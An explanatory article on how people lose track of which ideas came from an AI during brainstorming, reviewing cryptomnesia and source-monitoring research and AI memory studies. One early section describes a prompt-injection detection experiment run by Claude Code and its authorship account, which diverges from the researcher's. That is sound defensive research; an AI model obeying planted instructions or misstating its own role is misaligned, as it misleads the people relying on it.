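# Idea provenance and authorship when people brainstorm with AI

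## What does it mean to ask where an idea came from?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and many people now use them to think as well as to write. They describe a half-formed idea, read the chatbot's suggestions, keep some, change others and send the result back. This repeated exchange, in which a person and a model propose, pick and rework ideas, is a co-ideation loop. After twenty turns, the idea may differ a good deal from the one the person brought, and it can be hard to say whose it is.

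Psychologists have studied for decades how people mix up their own ideas with other people's. Experiments that replace the other person with a language model are recent and come mostly from researchers in human-computer interaction.

### An experiment with two authors

*Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty* is a good test case. It was posted on LessWrong, an online forum where many researchers publish work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. The post reports an experiment on whether a model gets better at spotting planted bad instructions after being warned that someone may have tampered with its inputs. The researcher had the idea and described it to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that can write and run programs. They worked through the plan in a text file. Claude came up with a simpler version that was easier to test right away, then designed the protocol,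 wrote the code, ran the experiment and analysed the results.

The experiment used a 2×2 design, with the planted instruction and the warning each either present or absent. Two models each ran 50 tasks in each of the four combinations, for 400 runs in total. The warning raised the share of cases in which OpenAI's GPT-4o clearly identified the planted instruction from 52% to 82%.

The idea was the researcher's in one sense, since nothing would have happened without him. But the 400 runs were based on Claude's version of it, and the post does not describe the version he first wanted to test, so a reader cannot tell how much the two differed.

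The post also gives two accounts of who did the work. In an opening note, the researcher writes that he deliberately kept his involvement minimal and that Claude carried out the whole experiment "on its own". Claude wrote nearly everything below that note, including the last line, which describes a collaborative design with "human-directed design decisions and critical review throughout". The accounts could both be true, since a person can choose the models, catch a few errors and still think of that as a small part. But someone who read only the closing line would give the researcher more credit than someone who read only his opening note.

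### Record, memory, feeling and claim

"Whose idea was it?" can mean several questions, which can have different answers. Idea provenance, the true record of where an idea and each later change to it came from, answers one of them. The finished text is a poor guide to that record. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) imagines a student who types every word of an essay after an AI has proposed its thesis and restructured its key paragraphs. A second student dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and has the model write the text. A detector of machine-written text would flag only the second student, even though that student did the thinking and the first took the thesis from the AI.

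Kim and colleagues built a program, CoTrace, that analyses the chat log instead of the finished text. It splits the joint work into goals, and each goal into requirements that can be checked one at a time, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a plan for a day in New York. A language model then links each requirement to the messages that contributed to it. A link is direct when a message states or changes the requirement. It is indirect when a message leads the other party to state it, as when the user reads the AI's draft, realises something is missing, and asks for it. CoTrace adds up the strength of the links to calculate each party's share.

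Across 638 real conversations, the models accounted for 11 to 26% of the shaping of goals, depending on the kind of task. They rarely set the overall aim, but they supplied a much larger share of the individual requirements, about a third in academic writing and nearly half in data analysis. A model made these estimates, though manual checks on a sample agreed with them more than 90% of the time. An account of where an idea came from therefore has to specify which level it describes, since the person may own the direction while the model supplied much of the detail. The experiment on planted instructions fits this pattern only partly, because Claude's simplification changed what the experiment tested.

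In *Nobody Did This*, a proposal for a research workshop, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) doubt that logs can settle where an idea came from. They argue that when people think in dialogue with an AI, no boundary forms between the two contributions, so a log has no boundary to record. That seems too strong for much of what people want to know. A full log of the planning for the 400 runs would show who first wrote down the 2×2 design. Their doubt is justified, though, for other questions, because the log would not show whether the researcher already had something like the design half in mind, or would have reached it alone by the following week.

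What the person remembers is a separate question. It depends on what they noticed at the time, because nobody can later recall a contribution they never registered as one. Kim and colleagues had ten people plan a trip with an AI and then look at CoTrace's analysis of their own conversation. Nine said it showed them things about the collaboration they had not been aware of. One agreed with the final plan but saw that the "micro decisions" had been someone else's. The group was small, all ten were frequent AI users, and they may have relied on the numbers they were shown, as Kim and colleagues concede.

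Psychologists call the feeling that an idea is one's own psychological ownership. It can be strong even when the person knows that the AI did the work. For *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026), people described one recent task with AI that felt like theirs and one that did not. When asked whether they could have done the task without AI, 42% answered "definitely yes" for the task that felt like theirs, against 63% for the one that did not. Two respondents had long wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but could not draw. They finally did so with AI illustrations, and the vision still felt like theirs. Only 52 people finished the survey, most of them heavy users from the researchers' own circles, so the percentages can't be generalized to other people. The individual cases are still enough to show that a person's feeling of ownership can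 differ from where the work came from.

What people publicly claim about authorship can differ from what they believe about it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, on personal texts such as postcards generated by GPT-3, an early large language model. Participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of these texts, yet they often didn't name the AI when declaring an author. Bad memory cannot explain the omission, since the same people said the text was not theirs. Some respondents in the survey by Wei and colleagues did not mention AI because they were proud of the work and feared that mentioning it would erase their share of the credit. The LessWrong researcher, by contrast, publicly claimed less than he might have.

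Knowing where an idea came from doesn't settle who has to answer for it if it turns out to be wrong. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026), a position paper, gives the example of a scientist who reviews a colleague's manuscript and submits an objection that a model wrote. The objection has the same origin whether the reviewer has checked it, agrees with it and is ready to defend it, or cannot evaluate it at all.

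### Losing track in both directions

Authorship erosion occurs when a person, over repeated turns, loses a correct memory or a felt sense of which contributions were their own. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) similarly describes AI help as "eroding writers' felt authorship" even while the quality of the text holds up. Imteyaz and colleagues use a related term, "contribution dissolution", to describe a process that begins with a single worker's uncertainty about what is theirs and then spreads to the people they work with.

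The most obvious error is taking credit for the AI's idea. When people do this without realizing it, psychologists call it cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. People also make the opposite mistake when they have an idea, the AI writes it up well, and they later believe the AI helped come up with it.

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) measured both errors. Their 184 participants thought up short ideas for problems such as ocean plastic waste, then wrote a sentence about each idea. In another 2×2 design, they did each step sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. A week later they reread the sentences and, for each one they recognised, said whether they had come up with the idea behind it alone or with AI support.

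| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Right about the idea's source | What a wrong answer means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Person alone | 92.4% | Crediting the AI with one's own idea |
| With AI | Person alone | 37.7% | Claiming the AI's idea |
| Person alone | With AI | 64.0% | Crediting the AI with one's own idea |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | Claiming the AI's idea |

Participants who had put the chatbot's idea into their own words claimed the idea as theirs more than half the time. When the chatbot had only helped with the wording, participants credited it with their own idea more than a third of the time.

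Papers on this subject often report such gaps as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Being right 92.4% of the time means odds of 92.4 / 7.6, or about 12 to 1. Being right 37.7% of the time means odds of 37.7 / 62.3, or about 0.6 to 1. Dividing 0.6 by 12 gives an odds ratio of 0.05, where 1 would mean no difference. Zindulka and colleagues accurately report that the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower, but this is easy to misread as participants being right one-twentieth as often as before. They were still right about 40% as often.

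The harm from misattributing an idea depends on the direction of the error. Zindulka and colleagues point out that someone who remembers the AI's material as their own may rely on it more than they should, or may think less of their own expertise when they learn that the material contains a mistake. Someone who attributes their own idea to the AI loses credit they earned.

The experiment shows that people lose track of sources when they and an AI share the work. The definition also includes the claim that this loss deepens with every turn. That is plausible, but it is an inference, because the participants worked through two separate steps in one sitting, which is very different from a fifty-turn conversation.

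### One person's ideas and everybody's

Everything so far concerns one person and one idea, but a group raises a separate problem. Suppose ten people each ask the same chatbot for five ways to reduce plastic waste. The five proposals on each list are quite different from one another, but if all ten lists contain the same five, the group has five ideas when it might have had fifty. Homogenization is a rise in the similarity of ideas or texts across different people.

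Researchers usually measure how similar ideas are with embedding similarity. A model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. The average score over all pairs of ideas from one person shows how varied that person's ideas are, and the average over pairs from different people shows how alike the group's ideas are. The score doesn't show where an idea came from, because two people who copied the same chatbot can score the same as two who had the same thought independently.

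Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, compared people who brainstormed with ChatGPT and people who used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts for creative work. Each person's ideas were about as varied with either tool, but ideas from different ChatGPT users were more alike. Anderson and colleagues had suspected this, and had also thought that ChatGPT might make its users feel more creative, which would make the narrowing harder for any of them to notice.

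This kind of comparison supports a claim about causes only if the people in the two groups were alike to begin with. Researchers usually address this with a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets the AI. With enough participants, differences in talent or effort tend to even out, and a gap between the groups that is too large to be chance (a "statistically significant" one) can be attributed to the AI. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers of short stories ideas from a language model. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative and more enjoyable, with the largest gains among the less creative writers, but the stories as a collection became less diverse. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* and found a small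 but statistically significant homogenizing effect.

Whether a group's ideas converge seems to depend on who supplied them. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment in which native and non-native speakers of English wrote creative metaphors without AI, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI refining their own ideas. Using the AI's ideas reduced diversity among both native and non-native speakers, while having the AI refine the writers' own ideas preserved the diversity that non-native speakers brought. This is only one experiment on metaphors, but its conditions roughly match the mixed cases that Zindulka and colleagues studied, where people most often remembered an idea as their own when they had taken it from the AI and worked it out themselves, the same arrangement that reduced diversity in the metaphor experiment.

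If that holds more widely, it weakens a common way of judging ideas. When two colleagues arrive separately at the same plan, each has some reason to count the other's agreement in the plan's favour. But if both got the plan from the same model and remember it as their own, their agreement is mostly evidence of what that model tends to suggest. This is an inference from combining the memory results with the group results, and none of these experiments tested it.

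## How does memory decide whose idea it was?

When a researcher has a sudden insight about new data, it could be a new idea or a memory of something a colleague said in a hallway. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017) use this example in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory* to ask what makes the person think the idea is new. Psychologists call the process of judging where an idea came from source monitoring. They developed the theory and ran the main experiments years before ChatGPT, mostly on people who brainstormed with one another. The results help explain why participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study made most of their mistakes about ideas that both they and the chatbot had worked on.

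### Memories carry no labels

The standard account comes from *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993). Johnson and Mitchell explain it in an encyclopedia entry with the same title, starting from the claim that a memory usually has no tag specifying its source, so people have to infer the source when they remember it.

The inference depends on which features of an event the person stored and can later recall. These include sights and sounds, time and place, meaning, emotion and the person's thoughts at the time. The person compares what they recall with what they expect different kinds of memories to be like. Things people saw or heard tend to leave more perceptual detail and a clearer time and place, while things they thought up tend to leave more traces of their own mental effort. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers a news story with sound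 but no pictures, and so may attribute it to the radio.

People usually make this judgement quickly and without noticing, but they can also check it more slowly. For example, someone might vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town that week. According to Johnson and Mitchell, people tend to check slowly when a mistake would have serious consequences and rely on the quick judgement for most everyday remembering. Errors are more common when people were distracted during the event, when the possible sources resemble each other, and when people have little time to decide.

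If the details are weak, people can still go by how familiar an idea seems and how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call fluency. Marsh and Bower built a model on this in *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993). In the model, each idea has a strength in memory, which the person compares with two cut-offs. An idea below the lower cut-off seems new, one above the higher cut-off seems like the person's own, and one in between seems like somebody else's. This works most of the time because people's own ideas are usually stronger in memory. It fails when another person's idea becomes strong enough to pass the higher cut-off, or when an old idea fades below the lower one and seems new.

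### The first experiments

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the first experiments on cryptomnesia in 1989, and most later researchers copied their three tasks. People in a group took turns naming members of a category. Each person then tried to recall only their own answers (the "recall-own" task). Finally, each tried to give answers that nobody had given before (the "generate-new" task). A person could therefore mistakenly claim someone else's answer or offer an old answer as new.

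*Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (Plagiarism Today, 2018) puts the rate of plagiarism at 3 to 9% of cases. *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (Elliman, 2009) reports that the 9% came from the generate-new task. These rates were above chance, but some of the errors may have been guesses. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) notes that Brown and Murphy required people to recall as many answers as they had originally given, even if they couldn't remember that many. Later experiments mostly let people leave blanks.

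Marsh and Bower replaced the human group with a "computer partner" that took turns with the participant finding words in a puzzle. Their participants plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's did. So people were already claiming a machine's contributions as their own thirty years ago. The higher rate can't be attributed to the machine, though, because the puzzle was too different from Brown and Murphy's task.

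Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1997) used a task closer to ordinary brainstorming, in which participants took turns suggesting solutions to a problem and later tried to think of new ones. According to Elliman, participants presented fewer old ideas as new when the experimenters told them to check carefully where their ideas came from, and more when they had to hurry. In all four experiments, they identified sources more accurately when asked where each idea on a list came from than when they were busy solving the problem. So they often still had the information about an idea's origin but did not use it.

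The similarity of the sources also matters. In *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm*, Landau and Marsh (1997) varied how easily people could tell their own solutions from their partner's. In the recall-own task, people claimed more of their partner's solutions when the two were hard to distinguish and fewer when they were easy to distinguish. Neither change affected how often they offered old solutions as new. This fits the theory, because avoiding an old idea only requires noticing that it is old, whereas recalling one's own ideas requires knowing who had them.

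### Improving an idea and imagining it

Brown and Murphy's participants heard each answer once and did nothing further with it. Louisa-Jayne Stark and Timothy Perfect, psychologists at the University of Plymouth, thought that people who plagiarise in real life have probably spent time developing the idea first, so they added a step in which participants worked on the ideas.

In *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (Stark, Perfect and Newstead, 2005), groups of four invented unusual uses for everyday objects. The participants then improved a quarter of the ideas, imagined and rated another quarter, heard another quarter a second time, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they tried to recall their own ideas. Improving and imagining ideas helped them equally to remember the ones that were theirs, but only improving made them claim more of other people's ideas.

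In a second experiment, Stark and colleagues offered money to participants who avoided plagiarism. Elliman reports that 75% still claimed at least one idea that wasn't theirs, and that nobody earned the reward. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, attribute the result to the kind of thinking that improving an idea requires. Suppose someone suggests using a brick as a doorstop, and you decide to carve it, paint it and mount it on cork so that it won't scratch the floor. A week later, your memory of the doorstop includes traces of your own inventing, which people use to recognise their own ideas. If you no longer remember hearing the suggestion, the idea seems to be yours. If you had only imagined the brick against a door, you would remember a mental picture, which is easier to tell apart from a memory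 of having the idea.

Perfect and Stark review their tests of several other explanations. An improved idea has more detail, which might make it seem like one's own. But when people imagined ideas that somebody else had already improved, they claimed no more of them than of ideas they had left alone. To test whether people simply claim good ideas, another experiment gave participants ratings of their ideas that supposedly came from judges but were arbitrary. The number of improvements affected how often people claimed an idea, but the rating did not.

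The 2012 experiments tested whether people claim improved ideas as their own because they have adapted those ideas to their own lives. Students wrote down three improvements to each idea, some for their own use and some for a person over 65. One experiment had 27 students and used everyday objects. The other had 29 and used ways to improve university and city life. The table gives the share of ideas that came from someone else but that students listed as their own a week later.

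| What the student had done with the idea | Uses for objects | University and city life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Imagined it | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Improved it for their own use | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Improved it for an older person | 36.2% | 41.1% |

Improving an idea for a stranger led to as much plagiarism as improving it for oneself, so personal relevance doesn't explain the effect. The students still remembered some of the sources. Someone picking at random would have been wrong about 75% of the time, because three-quarters of the ideas in each group of four came from other people.

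These results also suggest that familiarity alone doesn't explain the errors. Imagining and improving strengthened people's memory for their own ideas equally, so under Marsh and Bower's model both should have pushed other people's ideas over the upper cut-off, but only improving did. Familiarity may still explain why people offer old ideas as new, since it is a reasonable guide to whether an idea is old. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, a 2013 review of two decades of this research, concludes that source monitoring is the most plausible account of cryptomnesia.

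It is less clear how little work is enough to make an idea seem like one's own. In Elliman's own experiment, a student project with 37 participants, reading a partner's idea aloud didn't lead people to claim it more often, but improving it did. Elliman also describes a 1988 study by Wicklund, Reuter and Schiffmann, in which people who translated or summarised unfamiliar ideas then tended to claim they had already known them. Wicklund and colleagues suggested that this effect is stronger the more people feel they have given the idea a new form. Rewording an idea may therefore have some of the same effect as improving it.

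Perfect and Stark report that improving ideas once could triple the number people plagiarised, and that improving them twice led to as many as 13 times the usual number. Imagining the ideas repeatedly had no such effect. People also plagiarised more of the ideas they had improved when the memory test came after a longer delay.

### How generating helps one kind of memory and harms another

People remember things they produced themselves better than things they read or heard. Psychologists call this the generation effect. One explanation, which Hollins and colleagues mention, is that producing something makes it more distinctive in memory.

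Normally this should also help people remember the source, because a trace of mental effort is good evidence that an idea was their own, as long as other people's ideas lack it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of a person's own ideas have a clear trace of effort and only 10% of their partner's do. If the two contributed equally, the odds that an idea with such a trace is the person's own are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. Now suppose the person has improved all of the partner's ideas, and 80% of those have the trace too. The odds fall to 90 to 80, or about 1.1 to 1, little better than a coin toss. Improving the partner's ideas has made them easier to remember, but it has also removed most of the difference that showed whose they were.

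The generation effect also helps explain why people credit their own ideas to others. The three-task experiments could hardly detect this, because people only had to recall their own ideas. Hollins and colleagues had people generate ideas in pairs and then recall either their own or their partner's. People put their own ideas on the partner's list more often than the reverse. Their own ideas came to mind more easily, even when they were trying to recall their partner's, and they did not filter out their own well enough.

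Improving ideas reversed this pattern in an earlier experiment. Perfect, Field and Jones (2009), in *Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors*, paired each participant with an actor who claimed to be an expert on one of the two topics. According to Hollins and colleagues, participants gave away ideas more often than they took them when nobody had improved the ideas, but taking was more common when participants had improved them. Hollins and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from this one study because it also varied the partner's expertise.

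People can credit some of their own ideas to others and still overstate their share of the whole. Ross and Sicoly (1979) asked people, including students and supervisors who had worked together on a thesis, how much they had contributed to joint work. Hollins and colleagues note that the two partners' estimates often added up to more than 100%.

### What this predicts for a chatbot

None of these experiments used a language model, so their implications for chatbots are predictions. A colleague's suggestion comes with a voice, a face and a location. A chatbot's suggestion appears as text on the same screen as the user's own words, and once the user pastes both into a document, the chat layout no longer separates them. The suggestion is also likely to resemble what the user was already thinking, because the model wrote it in response to the user's last message. Landau and Marsh's results suggest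 that this similarity will lead people to claim more of the model's ideas as their own. Users are also usually trying to solve a problem, and Marsh, Landau and Hicks found that people were worst at keeping track of sources while doing that.

The effect of fluent writing is harder to predict. If only strength in memory mattered, people could mistake a clear, memorable suggestion for their own just from reading it. On Perfect and Stark's account, reading it should cause few errors, and the errors should begin when the user reworks it. Zindulka and colleagues' experiment fits the second prediction better, since people claimed far more of the chatbot's ideas as their own when they had written them up themselves.

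Brainstorming with AI consists largely of reworking ideas, which editable text makes easy. Each change a user makes to a suggestion is an improvement of the kind Stark and Perfect studied. Their participants improved an idea once or twice, while someone in a long chat may do it ten times, and the experiments don't show whether the errors keep increasing after the second time. Turns in which the user only types "make this better" probably matter much less, because the model does the inventing. The user is then in much the same position as the participants who imagined ideas that somebody else had improved.

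The theory also gives reasons to expect the opposite mistake, in which users credit the model with their own ideas. When the model writes up a user's idea, the user remembers reading polished sentences that they put no effort into. They may also guess based on who usually supplies the ideas. Marsh, Landau and Hicks found that people in larger groups credited more of their own ideas to others, which is a sensible guess when most of the ideas did come from others. A user who knows that the model wrote most of the text may make the same guess about their own idea.

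A human partner also remembers the conversation. Elliman gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who presented a theory of bisexuality that had come from his colleague Wilhelm Fliess a couple of years earlier. Fliess was in a position to object. A partner's presence also seems to help, since Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini found in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* (1999) that people plagiarised more when they recalled ideas alone than when their partner was there. A chatbot won't object when a user presents its idea to colleagues as their own. The chat log records who wrote what, which most conversations between people do not, but it only helps someone who doubts their memory enough to check.

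## How well do people remember which ideas came from the AI?

The older experiments predict that people will claim a chatbot's idea as their own once they have reworked it, and will sometimes credit the chatbot with their own ideas. Zindulka and colleagues tested this directly and found both errors. It is harder to tell from their data how much the participants remembered and how much they guessed.

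### Forty ideas and a surprise test

The 184 participants lived in the United States or Britain, and three-quarters used AI tools at least several times a week. Each worked on eight problems from a pool of ten, such as how a family doctor could help older patients take their medicines as prescribed. They entered five ideas per problem, each one to three keywords long, for a total of 40 per person. A chatbot was available for every other problem.

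Once participants had all 40 ideas, they wrote one sentence about each, this time with the chatbot available for every other idea. One participant, for example, had thought of "each writes a paragraph" as a fair way to split a group essay, and the chatbot turned this into a sentence about students combining their efforts.

The test about six days later had 60 sentences, 40 from the participant's own solutions and 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, participants judged the source of the idea and of the wording, answering "on my own" or "with AI support", and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The test did not show the original keywords. Fewer than 10% of participants had guessed that the session would be about remembering their earlier work, so probably few had kept notes.

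Participants recognised 86.9% of the solutions they had worked on, and were least likely to recognise those where the AI had helped with both steps. They also falsely remembered working on more than a quarter of the solutions they had never seen. This rose to 39% for new solutions to familiar problems, even though Zindulka and colleagues had put a distinctive name in each of these to make it stand out, such as "AquaClean" for a genetically modified kelp that collects microplastics.

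### The wording matters about as much as the idea

The table gives the main results for the solutions that participants recognised. The last column shows how strongly their confidence about an idea's source was related to whether they were right, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea | Confidence and accuracy (idea) |
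|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Person alone | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 | 0.23 |
| With AI | Person alone | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 | −0.09 |
| Person alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 | 0.00 |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 | 0.23 |

The percentages come from a statistical model that works in odds. The odds ratio is 0.05 for an AI idea in the person's own words and 0.14 for the person's own idea in a sentence written with AI. Multiplying the unaided odds of about 12.2 to 1 by 0.14 gives 1.7 to 1, or 63%, which differs slightly from the table because of rounding.

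When AI helped with both steps, participants were right 79.3% of the time. If these two effects had been independent, the odds would have been 12.2 × 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.085 to 1, and participants would have been right only 8% of the time. The model accounts for the difference with another factor, called an interaction, which multiplies the odds by 45.3.

A correction that large suggests there is a simpler way to describe the data. Instead of asking how often participants were right, we can ask how often they said the idea was their own:

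| | Person wrote the sentence | AI helped write the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own idea | 92.4% | 64.0% |
| An idea from the AI | 62.3% | 20.7% |

The large interaction between who had the idea and who wrote the sentence is now gone. People's odds of saying "mine" are about seven times higher if they had the idea, regardless of who wrote the sentence, and between six and seven times higher if they wrote the sentence, regardless of who had the idea. So when people judged where an idea came from, who wrote the sentence affected their answer nearly as much as who had the idea.

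Zindulka and colleagues conclude that mixing human and AI work is especially bad for source memory, and they suggest keeping the AI's role consistent. The second table fits a different reading. Participants may have been about equally good at telling their ideas from the AI's in every condition, but biased towards answering "mine" when the wording was theirs and "AI" when it wasn't. This bias would have favoured the right answer when the same party had both come up with the idea and worded it. If so, letting the AI do everything would make people's usual guess correct more often without improving their memory.

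Participants were better at remembering who wrote each sentence than who came up with the idea. They were right about the wording at least 79% of the time in every condition, and their answers shifted by only 9 to 13 percentage points depending on where the idea came from. This isn't surprising, since they could reread the sentence but had to reconstruct the idea behind it.

### Being confident didn't help

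Participants' confidence in their answers about ideas was around 80 out of 100 in both mixed conditions. They were about as confident when the ideas were AI ideas they had written up themselves, although most of those answers were wrong.

People can be too confident overall and still sense which of their answers are likely to be wrong. When participants had done both steps alone, they were about 11 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. In the mixed conditions, the difference was less than two points, too small to distinguish from chance. For AI ideas in the participant's own words, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was slightly negative. Someone who checked only the ideas they felt unsure about would therefore miss most of the errors in the cases where errors are common.

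Confidence was more informative about the wording than about the ideas, and for wording it tracked accuracy in all four conditions. At the end of the test, participants also estimated how well they had done overall. Their estimates were on average 12% too high for ideas and 6% too high for sentences. Participants who thought they had done well on the ideas did not reliably do better than the rest.

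### Separating memory from guessing

When there are only two possible answers, people will often be right by luck. Psychologists use a multinomial processing tree to estimate how often this happens. The tree sets out the mental steps that could lead to each answer and gives every branch a probability. A computer then searches for the probabilities that best reproduce the answers people gave.

Zindulka and colleagues fitted one tree for ideas and another for sentences. In the tree for ideas, participants recognise an idea that came from the AI with probability 0.86, so they recognise 860 out of 1,000. They remember the source of a recognised idea with probability 0.39, which gives 335 right answers from memory. They guess the source of the other 525, and they guess "AI" with probability 0.43, which gives another 226 right answers and 299 wrong ones. In total, they are right about 561 of the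 860 ideas they recognise, or 65% (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43).

When people don't remember the source of one of their own ideas, they guess correctly that they had it "on my own" with probability 0.57. Their predicted accuracy in the tree model is therefore 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.57 = 0.74, or 74%, compared with 65% for the AI's ideas, although they remember the source of only 39% of ideas in either case.

For sentences, the tree model estimates that people remember the source 62% of the time. When they don't, they guess "AI" 60% of the time, whereas they tend to take ideas as their own when they forget the source. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that this is because an idea resembles a thought, while a fluent sentence resembles what a chatbot produces.

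These averages hide the mixed cases. The 65% covers both the AI ideas that participants wrote up themselves, of which they correctly attributed 37.7%, and the ones the AI also wrote up, of which they correctly attributed 79.3%. The tree can't produce a figure as low as 37.7%, because even a person who never guessed "AI" would be right about the 39% they remembered. Zindulka and colleagues found that the tree did not capture how answers varied from one solution to the next, and they warn that its values describe average behaviour.

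The tree may be missing an effect of who wrote the sentence on both memory and guessing. In a rough calculation that allows for this effect, the four percentages for ideas fit exactly if people remember the source 30% of the time when they wrote the sentence and 43% of the time when the AI helped. The difference in guessing is much larger. People who have forgotten the source would guess "AI" 11% of the time when they wrote the sentence and 63% of the time when the AI helped. Four unknowns will always fit four numbers, so the exact fit isn't evidence for this explanation. The calculation does show that a change in guessing could account for most of the gap between mixed and unmixed work, with a smaller change in memory.

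The published tree also has one memory value for all ideas, whether they came from the person or the AI. It can show that source memory was poor, and worse for ideas than for sentences, but not that people remember the source of an AI idea less well than the source of their own. Zindulka and colleagues have made their data and code public, so anyone could fit a version with separate memory values for the person's ideas and the AI's.

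### Reading the source off the page

If people's guesses varied from sentence to sentence, they may have been relying on style. When asked about their strategies, 58.2% of participants mentioned features of the writing such as tone, grammar, length, or British versus American spelling. Some clues were obvious, such as the phrase "top and tough buildings" in one participant's own sentence about climate change, which a chatbot would be unlikely to write.

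Style is a reasonable clue to who wrote a sentence, but in the mixed conditions, one party had the idea and the other wrote it up. A participant who credits the chatbot with an idea because they recognize its tone will therefore be wrong about every idea of their own that it wrote up. Other participants reasoned from the topic. One credited themselves with the ideas about ocean plastic mostly because they knew a lot about the subject.

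Zindulka and colleagues reply that participants can't have relied mainly on style, because they identified the source of the sentences 80 to 90% of the time, while people in studies of AI-text detection usually manage only 50 to 55%. I find this less convincing than it looks

Those studies asked people to judge writing by strangers. Here participants only had to tell their own writing from that of a single chatbot, which should be much easier. Correctly identifying who wrote a sentence is also weak evidence that they remembered whose idea it was.

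There is better evidence that memory errors played some part. In Stark and Perfect's experiments, people had to recall ideas with no text in front of them, and they still claimed more of the ideas they had improved. So people probably do misremember an AI's idea as their own after writing it up. There is less evidence of this kind for the opposite error, crediting the AI with one's own idea, and more of it could come from people guessing the source from the writing style. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing only the keywords at the test, or by having one person rewrite all the sentences in the same style beforehand.

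### What counted as an AI idea

In the AI conditions, participants had to paste text from the chatbot. They could delete parts of it but couldn't type anything themselves. Zindulka and colleagues did this to ensure that people used the AI's output, but it makes the task unlike ordinary work, where people retype, merge and partly rewrite suggestions. Pasted sentences keep the chatbot's style, so people may be worse at identifying the source of sentences in everyday documents than they were in this study.

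The rule also leaves some doubt about the AI ideas. A participant could think of an idea, describe it to the chatbot and paste back the chatbot's version. The experiment would record that idea as made with AI and count the answer "on my own" as a mistake. The unaided ideas don't have this problem, because the software locked the chatbot while participants entered them. Some participants who seemed to claim AI ideas as their own may therefore have been right.

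In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an essay came from a chatbot. They removed whatever the user had already said from each of the chatbot's replies, then compared the rest with the finished essay. A memory experiment could use the same method to check which ideas in the AI's replies first came from the AI rather than the user.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, with no special instructions. Newer models are better at matching a user's style and building on what the user has said. Both would make the user's and the chatbot's contributions more alike. In the older experiments, that kind of similarity led people to claim more of their partner's ideas, but nobody has repeated the chatbot test with a newer model.

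### One round and one test

The experiment had a single round, whereas in a co-ideation loop the sentence would go back to the chatbot for further changes.

Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, argues that many rounds of AI editing would make it hard for authors to tell their own wording from the AI's. Matsubara, an obstetrician, revises his manuscripts about 20 times. He thinks that if an AI edited the text between revisions, an author might gradually come to feel "I wrote this". He says that no empirical evidence addresses this, and he hasn't quite experienced it himself, since he uses AI only for a final check with a fixed prompt.

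Park and colleagues studied longer exchanges. Their 302 participants wrote an essay with a chatbot over an average of 4.67 turns, and one took 25. But the researchers asked about authorship right after the task and did not test memory later. The experiment that did test memory had no repeated turns, and nobody seems to have combined the two.

Zindulka and colleagues also tested memory only once, so their results can't show how much people forgot during the week. Some participants may already have been wrong about which ideas came from the AI within the hour. The University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), a press release about the experiment, says that the chance of correctly recalling an AI idea "falls to 37.7%" after seven days. "Falls" implies a higher earlier figure, which the experiment never measured.

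This matters less for Zindulka's practical point in the same press release that universities can't expect students to disclose their AI use accurately from memory. If people are already wrong on the first day, asking them sooner won't help much, and only a record made during the work would.

### When people only read what the AI wrote

No direct replication of the experiment appears to have been published yet. The closest is a University of Mannheim study of whether people notice and remember that they got a piece of information from an AI.

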